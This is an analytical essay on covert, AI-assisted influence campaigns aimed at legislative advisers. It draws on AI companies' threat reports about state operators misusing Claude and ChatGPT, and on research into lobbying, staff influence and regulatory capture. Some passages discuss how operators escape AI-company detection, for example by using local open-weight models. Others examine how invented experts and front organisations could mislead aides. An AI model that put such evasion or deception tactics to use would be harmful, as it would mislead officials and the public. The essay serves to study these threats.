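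The two activities share some preparation, and the record supports the claim that AI saves labour there. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation, consistent with the group known as Midnight Blizzard, that used AI at every stage from research to sorting the stolen data. It targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries and think tanks, and took mail from at least eight. Another operation, aligned with the Chinese government, tried to recruit informants in Syria although its operator knew no Arabic. The operator used Claude to draft the approaches in the regional dialect and translate the replies as they arrived, so the language barrier no longer mattered much. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security and not one of its own agencies.

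An influence operation could use the same abilities to write to advisers in a dozen capitals, and it could learn from stolen mail whom they trust. This is a reason to expect more attempts. How many would succeed depends on how the advisers respond. The espionage cases provide little evidence about that, because most accounts of them omit how many people replied.

Intelligence agencies have long recruited aides in person, without AI. An operation that recruits aides for information can later ask them for a legislative amendment, so a documented spying operation could become an influence operation without changing its personas. Proofpoint and the FBI could not have seen such a change unless a target had shown them the later messages.

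### The Breakout Scale

AI companies usually judge the impact of influence operations by the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories measure how far an operation's message has travelled beyond the accounts that started it.

| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | Batches of posts praising a Kenyan minister |
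| 2 | It appears on several platforms, or in several communities on one, with little sign that outsiders pick it up | The public side of "VAGue Focus" |
| 3 | Outsiders pick it up on several platforms | The Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | It spreads beyond social media into the news or broadcasting | The Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which used a radio station |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | "Dark Clark" |
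| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of the cases described here |

"Dark Clark" is the first category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny. It received that rating because the Polish politician responded in public. The research centre, the part of the operation that most resembles a campaign aimed at advisers, seems to have contributed nothing to the rating.

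The scale works reasonably well for propaganda, since a post that nobody shares has probably failed. CyberScoop, an American cybersecurity publication, calls engagement by outsiders an "imperfect but important indicator" of impact. However, the ratings are not quite comparable between companies. Anthropic put the Emirati operation in category 3 because it ran on several social media platforms, but by OpenAI's descriptions that alone would justify only category 2.

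The scale works badly for a campaign aimed at ten advisers. Suppose the crane manufacturer's fake engineers write privately to ten people around the committee chair, and four of them come to favour the exemption and tell her so. There is no post for anyone to share. An investigator who found the operation now would have to put it in category 1 or decline to rate it, although it had reached almost everyone it needed. If the exemption then passed and somebody could prove the connection, the operation would belong in category 6, having skipped every category in between.

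This kind of operation also has reason to avoid the wide publicity that an ordinary propagandist wants. If someone posted the false engineer's letter, other engineers might read it and ask who he is. A higher score could therefore be a sign that the campaign was failing.

OpenAI recognised this difficulty with "VAGue Focus", placing the public accounts at the low end of category 2 and saying it had too little evidence to assess the covert approaches. The same problem is less obvious in the activist case. Anthropic rated that operation category 2 because of its media outlets and amplifier accounts, and the private conversations, its most unusual part, had no visible effect on the rating. A reader who compared only the scores would conclude that this operation mattered less than the Burke Institute's promotional posts.

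A better measure for private campaigns would record how many replies the operation received, how long each correspondence lasted, and whether the operation's claims or wording appeared in memos and drafts. AI companies can sometimes observe the first two, because operators paste incoming messages into a chatbot for translation. That is how OpenAI could tell that "VAGue Focus" got few answers. Checking the third would require access to the target's office. The top category on the Brookings scale does include decisions as outcomes, but the scale doesn't help an investigator establish who caused them.

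### The campaigns nobody has found

The published cases cover only campaigns that somebody detected, could attribute at least roughly, and chose to describe. If successful campaigns are harder to detect than clumsy ones, the published cases make campaigns in general look less effective than they are.

Suppose sponsors run 100 campaigns against advisers and 20 of them change a decision. Suppose also that investigators find half of the 80 failures, because the personas are careless or the targets complain, but only a tenth of the successes. They will then know of 40 failures and 2 successes, an apparent success rate of about 5 per cent when the true rate is 20. If all 100 had failed, they would know of 50 failures and no successes. With only a dozen known cases, nobody could tell these two scenarios apart, so the absence of a proven success is weak evidence that none has occurred and no evidence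 that one has.

Success might also make an operation easier to find. A successful campaign involves more people for longer, and an odd exemption in a law gives opponents a reason to ask where it came from. The Bandera affair reached a legislator, and its details then became public. But that operation used newspapers, so anyone could retrace it.

Careless operators are probably over-represented among the known cases. The people behind "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT to write up their work for their superiors, which helped to get them caught, Linvill told NPR. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but told Claude their institutions and job titles. An operator who revealed less to a chatbot would be harder to identify, and one who ran an open-weight model on his own computers would leave no record at any AI company.

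According to OpenAI, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described at least hundreds of staff and AI models running locally. OpenAI learned of this later activity only because the user returned to ChatGPT to edit the reports.

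Even when an AI company finds an operation, it mainly sees the preparation. Anthropic says it can't see what happens once an operation is live, and relies on outside research and other companies for that. Investigators can search for the text of public propaganda but usually not for the text of a private letter, which is why so many of these cases end with a draft and no known recipient. Seeing the preparation also has an advantage, because the letters to the senator would never have appeared in a study of social media.

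Other biases exaggerate the danger. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were chosen as the most notable and novel. Security firms sell protection against the threats they describe. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI, which reported on foreign campaigns against American data centres, is not a neutral party because it wants to build such centres. These biases don't show that the cases are false, but they make the number of cases a poor guide to how common such operations are. A rise in that number might only reflect more investigators.

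Records from the sponsor's side would help most, since they could include campaigns that no target noticed. Investigators have a few, such as the GoLaxy documents and the reports that the "Dark Clark" operators wrote for their superiors. But NPR reports that those operators took credit for events they had not caused. Like OpenAI, their superiors may not have known which campaigns had worked.

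## How much lobbyists and staff change decisions

A sponsor who completely deceived the chair's aide and her favourite lobbyist could influence decisions only as much as those two can. Research on honest lobbyists and staff therefore gives a rough upper limit on what a covert campaign could achieve through them. The findings appear to conflict, because clients pay large sums for well-connected lobbyists, yet lobbying seems to have very little effect on which laws pass.

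### What clients pay for

Many American lobbyists used to work for a member of Congress. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied what happened to these lobbyists' revenue when their old boss left office. A senator's retirement doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax law, so a sudden fall in revenue must mostly reflect the lost connection. Using reports that lobbying firms filed every six months from 1998 to 2008, they compared lobbyists who had lost a connection with others whose old bosses, from the same party and chamber, were still in office.

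Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue, or about $182,000 a year at the median. The fall came within six months, and three years later revenue was still about 20 per cent down. In an earlier draft, they reported losses of 31 to 36 per cent when the departing politician had sat on the Senate's finance or appropriations committee or the House's tax-writing committee. Lobbyists whose former bosses had sat on none of the main tax and spending committees had no measurable loss.

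Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know*, compared the value of connections with that of expertise. They counted lobbyists as connected to politicians whose campaigns they had donated to, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. A contract was worth 8 to 10 per cent more if the team included someone with a relevant connection, but only 3 to 5 per cent more if it included a relevant specialist. When a legislator changed committees, for example from health to defence, connected lobbyists were more likely to start working on the new subject.

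Expertise still mattered somewhat. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26 per cent of the specialists belonged to the other party, compared with about 17 per cent of the non-specialists. Politicians seem more willing to deal with lobbyists from the other party who know the subject, as they would be if they wanted information from them. But specialists from the other party made up less than 8 per cent of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59 per cent.

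Connections to staff are valuable too. In *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain counted how many of a lobbyist's former office colleagues still worked in Congress during his first year of lobbying. A lobbyist with 128 such ties could expect about $155,000 more in revenue that year than one with 70. This is weaker evidence than the senators' departures, because a lobbyist with more ties may also be more experienced or more likeable. Still, in the published version, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), McCrain concluded that ties to former colleagues were the main reason these lobbyists were worth more. Egerod and McCrain also found that when one of a firm's lobbyists left for a job in government, the firm's revenue rose by 36 per cent, or roughly $320,000 a year.

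Some people who sell connections are not on any register. d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2024) studied former congressional officials who joined lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. These officials' arrival raised a firm's lobbying revenue by 10 to 20 per cent, about as much as the arrival of a middling registered lobbyist. Public records therefore omit some valuable intermediaries, which makes it harder for a sponsor to find them and for anyone to notice if one does.

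All these figures measure what clients pay, which need not correspond to any change in policy. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that clients get a return. A company may pay a connected lobbyist for early news of a committee's plans, or because its competitors have one, or so that its managers can tell shareholders they did something. It rarely learns whether a law would have passed anyway, so it could overpay for years.

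Even a client who judges a lobbyist's influence perfectly might pay a lot for very little of it. Suppose the exemption for existing cranes is worth $200 million to the manufacturer. A lobbyist who charges $182,000 is worth hiring if he raises the exemption's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. Connections could therefore command a high price even if their effect were too small for anyone in the committee room to notice.

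What lobbyists earn suggests that connections are scarcer than expertise. Bertrand and colleagues found no sign that specialists earned more when their subject became a hot topic in Congress, because other lobbyists moved into it. AI makes expertise cheaper still, and an invented engineer can offer only expertise, because he has never worked with anyone in a congressional office. To offer connections as well, his sponsor would have to deceive or impersonate someone who has them.

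### Who gets a meeting

Researchers had argued for decades about whether donors get meetings because they give money or because they already agree with the legislators they give to, since the two go together in ordinary records. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, separated them with an experiment. CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical, asked 191 congressional offices, all belonging to one party, to meet some of its members who lived in the district. All of these people had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen set of offices that they were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office knew it would be meeting donors.

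The people, the bill and the request were the same, so a single fact about the visitors changed who came to the meeting. Kalla and Broockman note that officials may instead have responded because mentioning the donations made the group seem to care more about the issue. They point out that access is often necessary for influence but not sufficient. The experiment measured who attended the meetings and did not track what the officials did about the chemical.

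The result is mostly discouraging for a covert sponsor. An unknown citizen who asks for a meeting will usually see a junior staff member. Americans' larger political donations are on the public record, so an office can check a stranger's claim to be a donor if it chooses to. But junior staff also draft text, and the aide in the harbour story was not a senior official, so a sponsor that wants one sentence in a bill may not need the meeting that donors get.

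### What lobbying does to laws

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, is the broadest study of who wins lobbying fights. The team chose 98 issues at random from those that lobbyists were working on in Washington and followed each for four years. According to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, they went through 20,000 lobbying reports and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides. Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, that they found no correlation between the money spent and which side won. About 60 per cent of the campaigns to change a policy failed, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

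Defending the status quo predicted success much better than money did. On most of the issues, little happened, according to a review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress has limited time, and a proposal can fail at any of a dozen stages, so opponents of change start with an advantage.

Money could still matter in ways that this method would miss. Rich groups may have won their main battles years earlier and now lobby only to keep policies that already suit them. Wealthy interests may also be on both sides of an issue, so that their spending cancels out. The study also began with issues that someone was already lobbying on, and according to the Cato review, the concerns of the poor hardly appeared among them.

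The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts this study with one by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared policy outcomes on about 2,000 survey questions with the positions of the 30 most powerful interest groups and the ten industries that lobbied most. These groups' positions predicted outcomes substantially better than public opinion did. The two findings can both be true, because a group that opposes change may win most of the time in a system where change is rare, yet gain little from spending more on its next campaign.

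A study of the 2009 American climate bill, which passed the House but not the Senate, also suggests that blocking is easier. Firms that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. One bill is not much evidence, but the result is consistent with Baumgartner's findings on 98 issues.

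Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated the effect of lobbying spending. She identified 538 separate energy policies in 445 bills that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. Treating each policy separately matters because policies move between bills. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, failed in an energy bill and then became law in the financial industry bailout. Of the 538 policies, 45 became law and 387 never reached the floor of either chamber.

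Lobbying reports show how much a company spent in total, but not how much it spent on each policy. Kang therefore modelled coalitions of energy firms as dividing their spending among policies to get the most from it, and estimated how much lobbying would have to affect policies to explain the totals. On average, all the lobbying together changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. One coalition acting without opponents would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 percentage points. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, so a change of that size was worth more than $6 million. Kang estimated the average return on lobbying at 137 to 152 per cent.

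These estimates assume that the firms correctly judged what their lobbying would achieve. If they spend out of habit or fear, the model will still produce an effect large enough to justify their spending, whether or not one exists. Kang also warns, in a summary for the London School of Economics, that lobbying may influence which policies Congress considers, and calls its effect on the content of bills a subject for future research. That leaves open how much lobbying affects provisions like the exemption in the harbour bill.

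Competition between lobbies explains only part of why lobbying has a small effect. Kang estimated that competing lobbies cancelled out about 20 per cent of one another's direct effects. A covert campaign might avoid this loss because its opponents would not know about it. Even then, its direct effect would be only about 1.25 times as large.

Covert campaigns can be attractive even if their effects are small. Suppose AI lets a sponsor run one for $50,000, and it has a tenth of the effect of Kang's $3 million, moving the odds by 0.12 points. With $500 million at stake, that is worth $600,000 on average, though more than 99 in 100 such campaigns would make no difference. A sponsor who considered only the expected return would run it, and many others might too. This is a reason to expect many campaigns that mostly accomplish nothing, but it gives little support to the idea that a sponsor could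 buy a particular law by deceiving the right people.

### Experiments on legislators

Spending records cannot show whether a briefing changed anyone's mind, so a few researchers have assigned briefings at random. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, did so in an American state legislature while he was an intern for its bipartisan Veterans Caucus. He met 76 legislators one at a time and gave each of them research on four bills, chosen at random from sixteen. The research described the problem, the current law and the cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 per cent of the others, an increase of more than 60 per cent.

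Zelizer persuaded mainly legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, much as the subsidy theory predicts. But information could also reduce support. His briefing on one bill mentioned a serious drafting error. The sponsoring legislator corrected the error before the vote, yet briefed members were still 17 percentage points less likely than the rest to vote for the bill. This is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out afterwards. If the pattern is general, legislators can continue to doubt a bill even after the problem that a trusted source pointed out has been fixed. Anyone who wants a bill to fail could therefore benefit from raising doubts about it.

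*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four later experiments that tried the same thing with real lobbyists. One took place in the same Southern legislature, where a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators in person and, for comparison, a caucus staff member gave the same information to others. The other three took place in a Northern state, where lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on education funding and asked them to post their support on Twitter.

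| Who gave the information | How | Measure of support | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus staff member, Zelizer's study | In person | Cosponsoring | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Caucus staff member, 2016 | In person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | In person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| College's lobbyist, 2016 | Email | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College's lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% |
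| Head of a colleges' association, 2018 | Email | Tweeting | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The three Northern experiments are less informative because hardly any legislator tweeted about the funding under any condition. In the 2018 experiment no legislator did, which could mean either that the letter was useless or that legislators never grant such a request. In the other two, the comparison group also received an email from the lobbyist asking for a tweet, so these experiments tested only whether adding research to the request helped. If the research had raised support by more than about two and a half points, the results would probably have shown it.

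The Southern experiment gives the best clue to why Zelizer's briefings worked and the lobbyists' did not. The advocate and the staff member presented the same information about the same bills face to face, and each met about nine in ten of the legislators assigned to them. Legislators also knew the advocate, who had been an intern in the legislature, attended caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on his own television show. The main difference was whom the two spoke for. The advocate wanted the bills to pass, and everyone knew it. The caucus took no position on the bills in Zelizer's original study, and a legislator could reasonably assume that its staff member would mention any problem.

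This explanation is plausible but less certain than the table suggests. By chance, two bills that were popular anyway made up more of the staff member's share. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the staff briefing raised support by 4.0 points, with a standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance) of 3.1, so that result alone could easily be luck. Combining it with Zelizer's earlier estimate gives an effect of about 4.8 points with a standard error of 1.5, compared with minus 1.2 for the advocate. The gap of 6 points is slightly more than twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the comparison mixes two years.

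Camp and colleagues also cite work by Christian Grose and others, who had a lobbyist approach legislative staff about an education budget item. Legislators' public support rose by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, but a conversation in the capitol building had no effect. If this result holds up, the persuasion came from the relationship, which an AI agent cannot build by taking someone to dinner.

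These results favour the sceptics about manipulation. The college's lobbyist had a real name, a real employer and years of acquaintance with legislators, and still failed to persuade them. Someone posing as an engineer who writes to a legislator could expect to do no better. But caucus staff were the only messengers in these experiments whom legislators seem to have believed, so a sponsor that misled a staff member about the contents of a briefing could have that person pass its claim on to legislators.

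Even then, the gain would be modest. A rise of 5 points across a chamber of 99 members means about five more cosponsors, and most bills do not fail for lack of five. *Talking Shops* (Zelizer, 2022) reports later experiments in which discussing a bill in a bipartisan caucus doubled legislators' support for it but rarely changed what happened to the bill.

### What staff do on their own

Briefing legislators is only a small part of what staff do. Political Science Now's *The Evolving Revolving Door Between Congress and the Lobbying Industry* reports that members of Congress have handed more policy work to their aides as workloads have grown, staff numbers have fallen and fundraising has taken up more time. An aide who decides which amendment the member sees has influence that no experiment on legislators would measure.

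*Exit Strategy*, a study of career incentives in Congress, offers indirect evidence that individual aides matter. Members who employed staff who later became lobbyists got more legislation through, especially in those aides' last terms. They also introduced more bills on health and commerce, the subjects lobbying clients most often care about, and gave lobbying firms more access. The researchers think the aides were showing off their skills to future employers. The peak just before the aides left fits this explanation better than the possibility that busy offices simply attract ambitious people. If the researchers are right, aides can shift an office's agenda towards outsiders' interests without anyone deceiving them.

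Aides also tell members what voters think. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about a hundred senior congressional staff to estimate opinion in their own states or districts on several issues, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. The staff were systematically wrong, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made less accurate estimates. Staff also tended to assume that constituents shared their own views.

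The groups may have misled the staff, or the causation may run the other way, since an aide who already believes that the district is pro-business has good reason to meet business groups. The survey does show that false beliefs about constituents can persist among senior staff, despite the polls and letters available to them. In the harbour story, the friend's report that people on the docks liked the exemption was also a claim about constituents, and the chair had no quick way to check it.

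Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found in a field experiment that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought, and so misjudged it. That makes a false report about public opinion easy to sustain but also less valuable, because a legislator who doesn't care what voters think will not change her vote on hearing it. The report would matter most to a legislator who asked what voters think.

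### Which decisions are most open

Intermediaries have the least influence over whether a prominent bill passes. By the time of a floor vote, legislators have heard from their party, their donors and the press, and one more opinion adds little. Reversing an established policy is hard even for people with lawful access and millions of dollars. Anyone who tried to get Congress to repeal a major tax by misleading lobbyists would be attempting something lobbyists themselves usually fail to do.

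Lobbyists and staff probably have most influence over the wording of a bill at an early stage, when one or two people hold the draft and nobody has taken a public position. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may do more at this stage, by helping to write provisions or by winning over the few legislators who control what moves forward. Clients also pay most for connections to the committees that write tax and spending laws, which is consistent with this. But there is little direct evidence, because none of the main studies measured how often an outsider's wording gets into a first draft. Baumgartner's team recorded who won, Kang recorded whether each policy passed, and the experiments tested whether legislators endorsed bills whose text was largely settled. McKay's work on committee amendments comes closest, and it found that fundraisers had the advantage.

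These studies are also almost entirely American. In many parliamentary systems, ministries write most bills and party discipline decides most votes, so the draft a sponsor would want to influence is one written by civil servants. The American studies don't measure how much outside advice changes those drafts.

An obscure subject helps a sponsor only if the adviser has no better source. The veterans' advocate was the only one lobbying on his bills, yet legislators, who could decline to cosponsor, did not follow him. The harbour aide is in a weaker position because he has to produce a draft and knows nothing about cranes. Technical details that somebody must fill in by a deadline are therefore more exposed to influence than positions that a politician can avoid taking.

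A detail matters more if the bill containing it is likely to pass anyway. Fewer than one in ten of the energy policies in Kang's study became law, so a clause added to an ordinary bill will usually fail with it. A clause in the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year, is much more likely to become law. Delay is also relatively easy, because most proposals fail without help. If the crane manufacturer wanted no bill at all, it might need only to persuade the aide that the cost figures required another six months of study.

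## What research on elite capture adds

Studies of lobbying mostly follow single bills or meetings, while research on capture looks at influence that has lasted long enough to seem normal, so that officials serve a small group without being asked. In development economics, elite capture means that village leaders or rich families take public benefits meant for others. Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In counterintelligence, elite capture means that a state has won over well-placed people in another country.

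Capture usually refers to a result, a policy that favours a few people at everyone else's expense, while manipulation is a method. An industry can capture a regulator without deceiving anyone, and a sponsor may gain nothing from deceiving an aide. So this research cannot establish whether a fake port engineer would succeed, but it does give some idea of what people had to do to gain a hold over officials and how much they got from it.

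### Village leaders and welfare programmes

Since the *Federalist Papers* of 1787, many people have believed that powerful interests capture local governments more easily than national ones. Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, built a model to find out when this would be true. In the model, two parties compete for the votes of poor, middle-income and rich citizens. Informed voters judge each party partly by how its policies would affect them, while campaign spending sways the rest. Some of the rich fund a lobby, which gives each party money in return for policies the lobby likes.

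To maximise its chance of winning, a party has to care more about some citizens than others. In the model, each poor citizen gets a weight equal to α*ₚ*, the share of poor people who are informed. Each rich citizen gets a weight of

α*ᵣ* + ℓχ*G*

where α*ᵣ* is the share of rich people who are informed, ℓ is the share of them who fund the lobby, χ is the power of campaign money to win votes, and *G* is the party's chance of winning. Campaign money works only on uninformed voters, so χ rises with their number.

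Suppose a district is 50 per cent poor, 40 per cent middle-income and 10 per cent rich, and that 20 per cent of the poor, 50 per cent of the middle-income group and 80 per cent of the rich are informed. Then 62 per cent of all voters are uninformed. If χ equals that share, half of the rich fund the lobby and the parties are evenly matched, a rich citizen has a weight of about 0.96 and a poor one 0.2, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1. The ratio would fall below 2 to 1 if half of the poor were informed, and all citizens would count equally if everyone were informed.

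Bardhan and Mookherjee found that local governments are not always easier to capture. Local voters may know less about politics, and the local rich may organise more easily, both of which increase capture. But local elections can be less predictable, which makes funding the dominant party less worthwhile. National parties can also move money to whichever districts have the most uninformed voters. A fuller version of the work, *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments* (2002), concluded that only empirical research could settle how the two levels compare.

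The lobby in this model pays for influence and doesn't lie, but the reasoning about uninformed voters probably also applies to uninformed officials. A covert sponsor may also resemble the national parties in the model, since it can use the same invented research centre wherever officials know least.

*Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) measured capture in Indonesian welfare programmes. The researchers surveyed 3,998 households in 400 villages and asked people to name the local leaders and their relatives. At the same level of household spending, families of formal leaders, such as village officials, were 8 percentage points more likely than others to receive free health insurance and almost 5 points more likely to receive a cash payment. Families of informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less likely to receive benefits.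 The 2013 working paper reported that formal leaders gained their advantage when officials handed out the benefits, not when they drew up the lists of eligible households.

The researchers also ran an experiment as the government expanded another cash programme. In half of the villages, officials chose the recipients with their usual test of household poverty. In the rest, a meeting of residents ranked households from poorest to richest, and in half of those villages invitations went only to local leaders. Alatas and colleagues found no capture under any of these arrangements. They suggest that this was because only about 12 per cent of households received the money, and a leader's family would find it harder to pass as destitute than as moderately well off. A similar limit may apply to what a false expert can claim. An invented engineer could safely exaggerate the cost of replacing crane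 software by a third, but would have trouble inventing an accident, because other people would expect to have heard of it.

Even where capture existed, it did little damage. Removing the formal leaders' advantage would have improved the programmes' effect on welfare by about 0.5 per cent on average. Testing household poverty more accurately would have improved it more than 20 times as much. Capture mattered little because leaders' families made up only about 15 per cent of the population and their advantage was modest. They were also only 9 per cent richer than other people, so money that went to them did almost as much good as money that went to their neighbours.

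Proving that somebody captured a programme or deceived an adviser therefore does not prove that the effect was large. If an operation reached the advisers on one bill in 20 and changed the outcome of one in 20 of those, it would change one bill in 400. But unlike a slightly richer neighbour, the crane manufacturer may want the opposite of what the ports need. A legal exemption also applies to every existing crane at once, so one changed bill could do more damage than many misdirected bags of rice.

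Alatas and colleagues also warn that avoiding capture can do more harm than capture itself. Governments that bypass village leaders lose those leaders' knowledge of who is poor. Similarly, a committee chair who stopped listening to outsiders for fear of manipulation would lose the port operators' figures and would probably write a worse law.

### How regulators come to agree with an industry

In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture, in which established firms use regulation to keep out competitors. Later writers extended the idea to rules that are too weak. In these accounts, regulators mostly act out of material self-interest. They may hope for a well-paid job in the industry, or fear legislators whom the industry supports. A small group with a lot at stake can also organise more easily than the public.

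Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, thought this left something out. In the two decades before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, American financial regulators repeatedly adopted the banks' positions, and many seem to have sincerely believed that this was good for the public, though plenty of people told them otherwise. In 2003, the main regulator of national banks received more than 2,700 comment letters on two proposals to override state laws. Most of the letters that were not form letters opposed the proposals, but the agency refused to change the central provision. This example is somewhat reassuring if the main worry is AI flooding regulators with comments.

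Kwak proposed that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circles. He called this cultural capture because it depends on unstated shared assumptions. It should matter most when an issue is complex and an agency has little capacity to study it, which describes the harbour aide's position well.

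People can share an identity on the basis of very little. Kwak cites experiments in which people trusted members of their own group more and treated them more generously, even when the groups were arbitrary. Trainee officers in the Swiss army did the same for their own platoons. Bank regulators had more than that in common with the industry, since many of them moved into it. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. During a visit to a large bank in 2010, an employee of a bank regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the employee for someone from the new consumer protection agency.

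A persona could imitate some of this with little effort by claiming to have attended the aide's university or to share his impatience with slow ministries, and a front organisation could claim to want the same safe ports. But the connections most likely to impress him are also the easiest to check.

Status is easier to fake, at least briefly. In one experiment that Kwak describes, researchers gave people a trivia quiz and then labelled some of them "stars", in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Before the crisis, banks drew status from their wealth and from the famous economists who supported their methods. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics of a risk model could still see that Nobel laureates approved of it. A front organisation can claim the same kind of support by listing famous scholars, as the Burke Institute did. The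 scheme fails once someone contacts the scholars, but an aide with a deadline may see no reason to do so.

Personal relationships would be hardest for an AI to imitate. Kwak attended a US Treasury briefing for bloggers, where the only material benefit he received was cookies. After a similar meeting, another blogger had written that he felt more sympathetic to the officials and had therefore been "corrupted, a little". Kwak also cites a study of supermarket cashiers, who worked faster when the colleagues directly behind them were more productive. This held only if their shifts often overlapped, presumably because the cashiers cared about the opinions of people they would see again.

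An AI agent could write to an aide every week, but Kwak cites evidence that people cooperate less when their partners can't see what they do. An aide might still come to value a correspondent's good opinion, as people did long before computers, though the tie would be weaker than the one between the chair and her friend. Industry's advantage here also came from meeting regulators often. Gary Gensler, then chair of the American derivatives regulator, said in 2011 that it had held 475 meetings in five months, probably more than 90 per cent of them with large institutions or corporations.

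Much of Kwak's evidence comes from games played for small sums, and it does not establish how much such feelings affect a regulation. Kwak accepted that in most cases nobody could prove that cultural capture had decided the outcome, because officials always have other reasons for what they believe. When people asked for proof, Kwak fully conceded this difficulty in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book that contains Kwak's chapter, called capture "a rather undisciplined political idea". If researchers can't show that real friendships changed a banking rule, they would find it at least as hard to show that a false friendship had changed a law on cranes.

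### Capture by AI companies

AI policy has the conditions that Kwak described. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who in this field often work for the dominant technology companies. Rapid change and concentrated resources add to the companies' advantage.

In January and February 2024, the team behind Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, including present and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They contacted nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. They asked how the industry influences American policy, and counted how many interviews identified each channel as important:

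| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | The prestige of executives and technical experts | 7 |
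| Media capture | Influencing the coverage that officials see | 7 |

These counts measure how many experts had noticed a channel or worried about it, not how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent regulation than about rules that shut out competitors, which only three mentioned. Wei and colleagues use the word "capture" only for cases where industry influence produces a policy against the public interest. Since the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, it would often be hard to agree on whether that had happened.

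Academic capture works through intermediaries and can happen without anyone being deceived or changing their mind. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies can support academics who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their views. They can fund a professorship, pay for time away from teaching, or invite an academic onto an advisory board. Over several years, officials will hear more from the academics whose careers the companies have helped.

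A front organisation could copy this by paying for the next study by an expert who already thinks replacing old crane software is wasteful. Its sponsor would still need real money and an organisation that could withstand a university's questions.

The experts also described how trade associations create the impression that an industry agrees. One considered this by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to an industry consensus. That gives a covert sponsor a reason to imitate several firms or institutes at once. In a concentrated industry, however, an official can ask the main companies what they think. An invented consensus would be more useful in a trade with hundreds of small firms, such as road haulage, where no official knows them all.

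Later work by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describes the companies' influence in stronger terms, as a growing threat to the rule of law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* summarises their findings, which include lobbying, large political donations, jobs for former policymakers and retaliation against whistleblowers. The arguments they encountered most often were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is needless red tape. This research shows the range of methods the companies use, but it doesn't measure how many laws those methods changed.

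Groups other than AI companies also have reasons to influence AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against creating a central AI regulator partly because doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would have reasons to press it to protect them. It adds that capture can happen without corruption. Wei and colleagues note that people can accuse their opponents of capture for selfish reasons. The accusation alone therefore isn't much evidence of who controls a policy.

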